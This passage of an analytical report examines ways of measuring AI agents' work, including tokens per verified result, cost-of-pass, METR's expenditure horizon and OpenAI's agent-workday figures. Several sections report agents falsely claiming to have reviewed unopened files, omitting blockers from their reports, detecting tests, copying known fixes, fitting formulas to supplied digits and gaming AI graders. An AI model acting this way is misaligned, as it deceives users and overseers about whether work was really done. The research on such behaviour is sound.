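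| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per completed task | 50,000 | 167,000 |
| Tokens per verified result, free checking | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens per verified result, with checking tokens | 350,000 | 224,000 |

A uses less than a third as many tokens as B per completed task, but B uses fewer per verified result. B's advantage grows when the work of checking is included, because A requires five checks for each correct result and B requires only 1.2.

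The choice of measure also changes estimates of how many human workers the AI's output equals. If every task would take a person an hour, 10 billion tokens a day would produce 25,000 workdays of completed tasks with A and 7,500 with B. If we count only correct results and ignore the work of checking them, the same tokens would produce 5,000 workdays with A and 6,250 with B.

The reversal depends on a good check. If the check accepts every right result but also a tenth of the wrong ones, 28% of A's attempts pass, and A appears to need 179,000 tokens per verified result, while B appears to need 196,000. A is ahead again, although 29% of its "verified" results are wrong, compared with 2% of B's. In this example, A appears to need fewer tokens than B whenever the check accepts more than about 7% of wrong results.

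Measuring a low pass rate also takes many attempts. A model that is right on 20 of 100 test tasks could plausibly have a true rate from 12% to 28%. For A, that means 179,000 to 417,000 tokens per verified result, a range that includes B's 200,000. Chen and colleagues found that token use varies between runs too, so measuring the average requires repeated runs. But over 100 tasks, a low pass rate is often less certain than average token use.

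### Retries and tasks a model never solves

For a finished batch, the formula divides the total tokens used by the number of verified results. If 1,000 attempts used 150 million tokens and produced 750 verified results, the average is 200,000 tokens per verified result. As with completed tasks, the formula predicts how many tokens a particular result will take only if every retry has the same independent chance of passing.

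Few real batches are so uniform. Suppose an agent spends 100,000 tokens per attempt on two tasks, with a 90% chance of passing one and a 10% chance of passing the other. The average chance is 50%, so the formula gives 200,000 tokens per verified result. But retrying each task until it passes would take, on average, about 111,000 tokens for the first and 1 million for the second, or about 556,000 per verified result.

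If the agent can never solve the second task, the batch figure is 222,000 tokens per verified result, but retrying it until it passes would never end. A company that wants every task done therefore needs the pass rate for each task and a limit on retries. The limit is a judgement call, since ten failures don't prove that a task is impossible. A task with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

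### Cost-of-pass

The same division in dollars gives the cost-of-pass, the expected cost of one correct answer. For each problem, *Cost-of-Pass* takes the lower of the model's cost-of-pass and a human expert's fee, so the result is finite even when the model can't solve the problem.

A cheap model can cost more per correct answer than an expensive one when the problems are hard. On two-digit addition, a correct answer cost $0.00005 with Llama 3.1 8B and about 400 times as much with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. On AIME problems, a correct answer cost $15.33 with Llama and $2.85 with o1. Llama failed on most of those problems, so most of the $15.33 was the expert's fee. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and prices have changed a lot since.

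By the same formula, a method that spends more tokens to improve accuracy lowers the tokens per verified result only if it raises the pass rate by a larger factor than the token count. A method that triples the tokens, for example, must more than triple the pass rate. If a model already passes 75% of the time, its pass rate can rise by at most a third, so no method that adds more than a third to its tokens can lower the tokens per verified result. Consistent with this, the researchers found that having models answer a question three or four times and taking a majority vote did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any of six benchmarks. Such methods can still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does serious damage, which the basic formula ignores.

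The researchers also found that random guessing scores misleadingly well on their own measure. They told Llama to pick answers at random on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. A guess is right a quarter of the time and costs almost nothing, so a correct answer cost about $0.0002. With the best real model, a correct answer cost $8.07, including the expert's fee where the expert was cheaper.

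The guesser is useless because nobody can tell which of its answers are right without checking. If each check cost $5, a correct answer from the guesser would cost $20. The researchers suggest including such costs and requiring more for a pass, such as several right answers in a row. A random guesser would get three in a row right only once in 64 tries on average.

### A benchmark of unsolved mathematics

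A mathematics benchmark published in 2026 shows how far tokens per attempt and tokens per verified result can diverge. Of its 113 problems, ten have known solutions and the rest were unsolved when the designers chose them. All are much easier to check than to solve. For some, a program tests whether an arrangement of numbers obeys the rules and beats the published record. For others, it compares the value of a proposed formula with a reference value to many decimal places.

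| Model | Average output tokens per problem | Problems solved | Output tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 37,100 | 13 | 0.32 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort, in Codex | 31,400 | 10 | 0.36 million |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 40,600 | 8 | 0.57 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22,200 | 3 | 0.84 million |
| Kimi K3 | 48,400 | 3 | 1.8 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61,800 | 3 | 2.3 million |
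| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80,300 | 3 | 3.0 million |
| GLM 5.1 | 61,300 | 2 | 3.5 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58,900 | 1 | 6.7 million |

The benchmark's write-up gives two counts of the problems GPT-5.6 Sol solved at maximum effort, 15 in one place and 13 elsewhere. Only the count of 13 is consistent with the write-up's token figures.

Average tokens per problem vary 3.6-fold between models, but tokens per solved problem vary 21-fold. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the fewest tokens per problem but ranks fourth in tokens per solved problem. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort used 0.32 million tokens per solved problem, but its successful runs averaged 18,400, so about 94% of its tokens were used in failed attempts.

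The figures in the lower rows could change a lot with one more solved problem. Kimi K2.6's figure, for example, would have halved. Newer, better models are now available and would presumably solve more problems.

Token use on failed attempts was a poor sign of how hard a problem was. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens when it failed problems with known solutions, but 73,900 on the hardest unsolved ones, probably because models give up sooner on very hard problems. In one failed run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it was "going to fail" and then submitted a guess. A count of completed tasks would treat that guess the same as a correct solution.

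The benchmark also shows that the number of verified results depends on how strict the check is. Many of its problems include the first five significant figures of the answer, which a mathematician might have from a computer calculation. Some models built formulas to match those digits. One submission added π/104 to a plausible expression, with no mathematical reason for the extra term. Others calculated the answer numerically instead of finding a formula. A second check, by a language model with a list of forbidden techniques, rejected such answers.

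Without that second check, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex would have passed on 60 problems instead of 10, and it would have used about 59,000 tokens per problem passed instead of 355,000. The same model at maximum effort would have passed on 29, at about 145,000 tokens each. The second check therefore moves the Codex version from far ahead to slightly behind.

Even the full check can be wrong, because agreement to 20 decimal places is strong evidence for a formula but doesn't prove it, and the language model could misjudge a borderline case. The reported token counts leave out the tokens that model used, so c is missing from the calculation.

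### False claims of completion

Current agents don't reliably report what they have and haven't done. If they did, a company could discard the incomplete work itself and would have less need for outside checks. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In two thirds of runs, the agent left some of the assigned files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

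Roughly half of all runs therefore ended with an incomplete review that the agent didn't disclose. Runs with false claims missed the researchers' planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent touched every file. Skipping a file also saves tokens, so an agent that did this would score better on tokens per completed task. If every run ends in a report, but only a third of the reports are based on all the files, the tokens per full review are three times the tokens per report.

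More capable models don't necessarily report on their work more faithfully. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, so the same model may report less faithfully in other software.

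The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and concludes from the unchanged scores that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone don't show this. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

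Obstacles that an agent leaves out of its report matter more to the measurement of work than open failures do. An agent that reports a missing file has failed openly, and the user can supply the file. But if the agent works around the missing file without saying so, the task still counts as completed, and the user is left to find the problem later.

### Proof checkers, hidden tests and human judges

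A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that tests every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. It accepts almost no wrong proofs, and running it takes no tokens. But the model has to write the proof in that language, which can take many more tokens than writing one for human readers, and those tokens count toward the attempt's total. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

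Software tests take nearly as little compute to run and cover far more everyday work, but they show only that a program behaves correctly in the cases tested. Hiding the tests from the agent stops it from writing code that handles only those cases.

Tests can also reject good work. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI audited tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, and found that 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for functions the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which was not named in the problem description. These percentages cover only the audited tasks and may not apply to the whole set.

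Bad tests distort token figures as well as scores. Some of the 100 repairs that every model failed in Bai and colleagues' experiment may have had tests that were impossible to pass, rather than being too hard. The tokens spent on them would still raise the tokens per verified result, even if the agent solved the problem on its first attempt.

Human evaluators can judge work that no program can test. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

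An agent would need 40 attempts on average for each acceptable project at a 2.5% pass rate, but only 2.4 at 41.3%. If the number of tokens per attempt had stayed the same, tokens per verified result would have fallen by 94% in 13 months, even though a count of completed projects might hardly have changed. The number of tokens per attempt has probably changed, so the real fall could be larger or smaller.

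Human checking uses no tokens, so the formula counts it as zero. This seriously understates the effort needed to verify work such as a building design, which might take an expert several hours to review properly. A company that relies on human reviewers should at least report their hours next to the token figure.

### Passing a check without doing the task

When a company rewards verified results, it gives its agents an incentive to pass the check by any means, including cheating. Endor Labs, which sells security software, looked for cheating in its tests of coding agents. It confirmed 17 cheats by Claude Fable 5.1 and 38 by Claude Opus 5, and removed them from the scores. It confirmed none by GPT-6 Astra, as an inspector cleared all 16 suspicious cases.

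The tasks were repairs to existing software, for which a correct repair was already available. An agent could copy it from the project's history, the web, or a repaired version on the machine. The copied code would pass the tests, and because copying takes few tokens, these runs would also have made the model look unusually efficient.

GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, which blocked most of these routes by confining the model to one folder and a list of approved commands. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, which left more of the routes open, so the comparison doesn't show that Astra is more honest. Endor Labs also thinks Astra was less inclined to reproduce known repairs from memory, but separating the two causes would require running both companies' models in the same software.

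A language model judge is open to a different kind of gaming. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but it is a plausible result of training a model against automatic graders.

A company can make gaming harder by hiding the tests, cutting off access to known solutions and having a person read a random sample of the work that passes. The company can also use the sample to estimate how many wrong results pass, and correct its figures. If 10% of the passing results in the sample are wrong, the true number of tokens per correct result is about 11% higher than the measured number.

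### Work without a cheap check

Most office work comes without a proof checker or a set of tests. Another analyst may need days to establish whether a market analysis is right. The mathematics benchmark avoids this difficulty because its designers selected problems that are easy to check. A measure that covers only such work may be a poor guide to other work.

Random sampling largely answers this objection. Suppose a company's agent writes 10,000 reports at 150,000 tokens each, and experts review 200 of them, chosen at random. If 150 are acceptable, the pass rate is about 75%, give or take 6 percentage points. The company can estimate that the agent used between 185,000 and 217,000 tokens per acceptable report, after reviewing only 2% of the work.

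Sampling estimates the share of the agent's reports that are acceptable, but it doesn't verify the other 9,800 reports. The company knows that roughly 7,350 of them are acceptable, but not which ones. Sampling also requires reviewers who broadly agree on what is acceptable. With a business strategy, for example, experts may disagree as much about the finished work as they did about the question. A larger sample won't resolve that disagreement, and in that case the company can report only tokens per completed task.

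### Partial and unequal results

A strict check gives no credit for work that is nearly right. If a legal review finds nine of ten problems in a contract, it fails, although a lawyer could add the tenth in a few minutes. Two agents can therefore have the same pass rate even if one's failed work is almost finished and the other's is worthless.

The simplest remedy is to repair the failures and include the tokens used for repair. Model B in the earlier example returns wrong results on 15% of tasks. If repairing each one takes another 50,000 tokens, B's pass rate rises to 90% and its average token use rises to 157,500 per attempt. Its tokens per verified result fall from 200,000 to 175,000. Repair lowers this figure whenever it takes fewer than 200,000 tokens per repaired result, so partial work counts only to the extent that it reduces the tokens needed later.

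*Cost-of-Pass* suggests a second remedy, scoring each result for usefulness and calculating the cost per unit of usefulness. This suits work that varies in quality, but the totals can be misleading. Ten reports that are each a tenth as useful as a good report would count as much as that report, even if nobody could use any of the ten.

Verified results can also differ enormously in value. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, would count as one result, and so would a correct solution to a homework exercise.

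*Cost-of-Pass* defends counting every success equally when each is worth about the same, as with customer queries that a support centre resolves. For other work, a company has to weight the results, and the weights depend on what it wants to know. Human time is the natural weight for a count of human-equivalent workers, because such a count is a claim about labour. Tokens then cancel out of any estimate of work already done, as they do with completed tasks, and matter only for projecting what a given number of tokens could produce.

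Weighting results by their value can change the number of tokens per result a lot. Of the 13 mathematics problems that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at maximum effort, seven had known solutions. Counting only the six new results raises its figure from about 320,000 tokens per result to 700,000. GPT-5.4 Pro also found three of those six, and finding the same result again adds little value. Counting only the three that GPT-5.4 Pro didn't find raises the figure to 1.4 million.

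Wrong results can also have negative value. If a support agent books a customer on the wrong flight, the damage may exceed the value of many queries it resolved correctly. *Cost-of-Pass* accounts for this by adding such losses to the cost of a failed attempt. These losses can be expressed in dollars, but there is no natural way to express them in tokens.

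## Money, running time and vendor task counts as alternatives

Money, the hours that agents run, or the number of tasks that a vendor says its agents have done could replace tokens as a measure of AI work. Money can account for much that has no natural cost in tokens, such as a wrong flight booking, an expert's time checking a result, or the rent of chips for an experiment. To be better than tokens, a unit would have to stay comparable across models, tasks and dates.

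### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure in dollars. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. It suits problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. Agents usually start ahead on these but level off sooner than people do, and the horizon is the point where the two curves of score against spending cross:

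horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Here s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) is the score people would reach with the same money. Spending includes tokens, wages and computing for experiments.

Suppose people charge $2,500 for each 1% they speed up a program, while an agent speeds it up by 2% for $1,000 and then finds no further improvements. People would charge $5,000 for the same improvement, so the agent's horizon is $5,000. Using the agent saves the company $4,000 compared with paying people.

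METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants, who estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and together made training 9.8% faster. It also had a language model estimate the hours behind each accepted change, and scaled those estimates up to match the contestants' own. This gave about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The true cost is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the published research that contestants drew on and much of the time they spent discussing ideas.

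METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the contest's record of March 2026. Each agent had 32 H100s, and METR spent up to $10,000 over five days on each run. All six seemed to make progress, but training times vary a little by chance, so an agent can seem to improve just by trying many changes and keeping the fastest time. When METR repeated the timings, the gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. The six horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300.

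The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and judged about 70% of them good enough to merge into the shared code. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading but rejected its trick of freezing part of the model just before training reached the target, because the trick was too closely tuned to this one test. The mergeable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

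METR's headline horizons count the whole speedup. They also depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest cost GPT-5.5 has the larger horizon. Counting only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup moves the crossing point as much as lowering the human cost from $2,500 to $1,500 would. Its horizon would then be somewhere between $120 and $3,300, and could fall by much more than 40%. The human cost also depends on wages. If a company could hire equally good people for $50 an hour, a 1% improvement would cost $800, less than METR's lowest case.

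Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so tokens would account for about $1,000 to $3,000 of a $10,000 run. By token count, an agent that reasoned at length and ran a few careful experiments would look more wasteful than one that wrote little and kept 32 chips busy for days. METR thinks its setup encouraged unnecessary experiments, but it doesn't expect a more efficient setup to change the horizons much.

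### Dollars across models and tasks

Dollars are easier to compare across models than tokens. A bill already reflects the tokenizer, the discount for cached text and the lower price of a small model's tokens. This works only with actual bills, because list prices can mislead about the total, as they did for Gemini 3 Flash. A bill also shows only what the customer paid, which may be more or less than the provider spent to run the model.

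Measuring in dollars also lets a company add up different kinds of cost on one task. Tokens per verified result leaves out a human reviewer's work, but its dollar equivalent, cost-of-pass, can include the reviewer's pay. GDPval, a set of professional tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues published in 2025, comes with cost measures that cover the model, the expert's review and the human work needed when the model's result isn't good enough.

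But spending is still an input. METR spent money on GPT-5's run and got no lasting improvement, so a company that reported only its AI spending would leave out what the work achieved, as it would if it reported only its tokens. Measuring money per result instead of tokens per result still requires counting the results.

### Falling prices

The main objection to money as a measure is that prices change quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, much faster than the general trend. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score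 of GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task.

If a company spends $1 million on AI in each of two years, the second million could buy 13 times as many answers of the same quality at Epoch AI's rate. The company's flat spending would therefore understate growth in the work done.

A company could use a fixed basket of tasks to restate its earlier spending at current prices, but the measures of price disagree. Zhu's capability-adjusted index fell by 40% a year. At that rate, the second million would buy only 1.7 times as much as the first, not 13 times. Costs other than tokens also change independently of token prices. If $2,000 of a $10,000 NanoGPT run went on tokens and the token cost fell to a thirteenth, the run would still cost about $8,150.

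Prices change over time, and the number of tokens needed for a task changes with each new model. But looking up old prices is easier than rerunning old models.

For many decisions, a company doesn't need to adjust for price changes. METR's horizon compares an agent with people using prices from the same date. If the agent becomes cheaper next year, its horizon grows because the company should give it more of the work. One analysis of METR's time-horizon data found that the best models cost about 3% as much as people on tasks the models complete half the time, and that this share didn't rise with task length. AI's cost relative to wages may therefore be steadier over time than its dollar cost or its token use.

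The horizon will be undefined if agents become better than people at every budget, because the curves will no longer cross. METR suggests instead dividing the human cost of reaching a fixed score by the agent's cost. In the example above, people need $5,000 for a 2% improvement and the agent needs $1,000, so the ratio is 5.

### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

Running time appeals to anyone who wants to count workers, because employers already measure human labour in hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on September 6, 2026, uses this measure. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been lower than the human total.

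The measure adds up the hours of all the agents. A researcher who keeps four running throughout an eight-hour day accumulates 32 agent-hours, or four agent-workdays. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, gives the example of a researcher whose agents run for about 25 hours in a day, which is roughly OpenAI's ratio. The running time is the same whether the agents produce five useful experiments, produce three useful experiments and two dead ends, or spend most of the day retrying failures and watching other jobs.

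Running time also depends on how fast the model generates text. If a provider doubles that speed, an agent that spends all its time generating text will finish the same job in half the time. Measured by running time, the company would seem to have lost half its digital workers, although it got the same work done sooner. Token counts don't have this particular fault, because the agent would use the same number of tokens at either speed.

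OpenAI says that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with measures like this one, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. It doesn't claim that its research has become three times as productive. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. People also deserve some of the credit for what the agents finished, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

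OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on November 18 and also compares agent use with the cost of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that running time in October averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The last row of the table converts that spending into human workdays at METR's wage of $150 an hour, or $1,200 a day, because OpenAI's own wages, which are probably higher, aren't public in this form.

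| | Mid-August | October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher, average | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.8 times |
| AI use per researcher per day, median | $600 | $2,400 | 4 times |
| Human workdays that money would buy | 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |

The fourfold rise in median spending in about two months fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which also values the use at list prices. Running time rose by less than half as much. Researchers may have moved to more expensive models, or their agents may have done more in each hour. The comparison is rough because running time is an average and spending is a median. A few heavy users can raise an average without affecting the median. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users, enough to pay for 19 human workdays at METR's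 wage.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. At that rate, a team of ten would give up four people to get agents for the other six, which values each remaining researcher's agents at about two thirds of a person. That is less than an eighth of the 5.7 agent-workdays in the table. A hypothetical trade is weak evidence, and some people may have been reluctant to give up colleagues. Still, the answers suggest that researchers don't value an agent's hour as highly as a person's.

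### Success rates by type of task

OpenAI's success rates are a better measure of work than its running times. The Rundown AI reports that agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

If researchers delegated 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, the agents would complete 69 human hours of work at March's completion rate and 138 at October's. Running time could have stayed the same while finished work doubled. Part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed between March and October.

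Success rates also differ widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models for users. If each attempt takes an hour, 100 agent-hours produce 79 successful checks or 25 successful coding tasks. A company that moved its agents from the coding tasks to the checks could triple its successes in the same running time, but the value of the work probably wouldn't triple.

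These rates depend on how OpenAI decides whether a task succeeded. For the September report, it used an AI classifier, estimated how long each task would take a person, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on the uncertain tasks, the published rates are too high. Interviewees in the November report complained of "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment, which a pass or fail on one task may not capture.

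Another approach is to measure whether research has sped up. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. This estimate doesn't depend on counting tokens or hours, but it covers a whole company, so it can't show which agents or tasks contributed.

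### Salesforce's agentic work unit

Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, offers its customers a measure called the "agentic work unit", which is meant to count the work produced from inputs such as tokens and computing. According to Axios, Salesforce had counted 2.4 billion of these units across its platform by the fourth quarter, with triple-digit growth from the year before. Madhav Thattai, who runs the company's AI business, argues that anyone can use up tokens by running an agent in endless loops, and that this is pointless if customers get little work out of it.

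That criticism of tokens is right, but it is hard to say what one work unit is. Salesforce says the formula is complex and its result is unique to each customer. Singapore Airlines uses the units to track how long agents take to resolve customer service issues, while the retailer Williams Sonoma uses them to judge how agents reason through product recommendations. One company is tracking speed and the other is judging quality, and neither example shows whether a resolved complaint counts as one unit or several.

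Like any count of completed tasks, a well-defined unit would stay the same when a customer switched to a wordier model, but converting units into workers would still require knowing how much human time each one replaced. 2.4 billion units would equal 5 million eight-hour workdays if each replaced a minute of human work, or 300 million if each replaced an hour.

Growth over time is just as hard to interpret. The number of units could double because customers gave the agents twice as much work, because Salesforce signed up more customers, or because the formula started dividing the same work into smaller pieces. Axios points out that Salesforce designed the formula, defines the unit and controls the benchmarks, and that without outside audits the units could become another vanity metric. Salesforce also sells the agents, so it benefits when the number is large. Employees could easily inflate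 their numbers on Meta's leaderboard, but everyone at least knew that those numbers counted tokens.

Salesforce could answer much of this objection by publishing a definition for each type of task, keeping it the same from year to year, and letting an outside auditor check a random sample of units. Customers can also measure the work themselves without waiting for Salesforce. An airline, for example, can count the complaints that its agents close and that passengers don't reopen within, say, a month, then divide the full cost of the agents and their human supervisors by that number.
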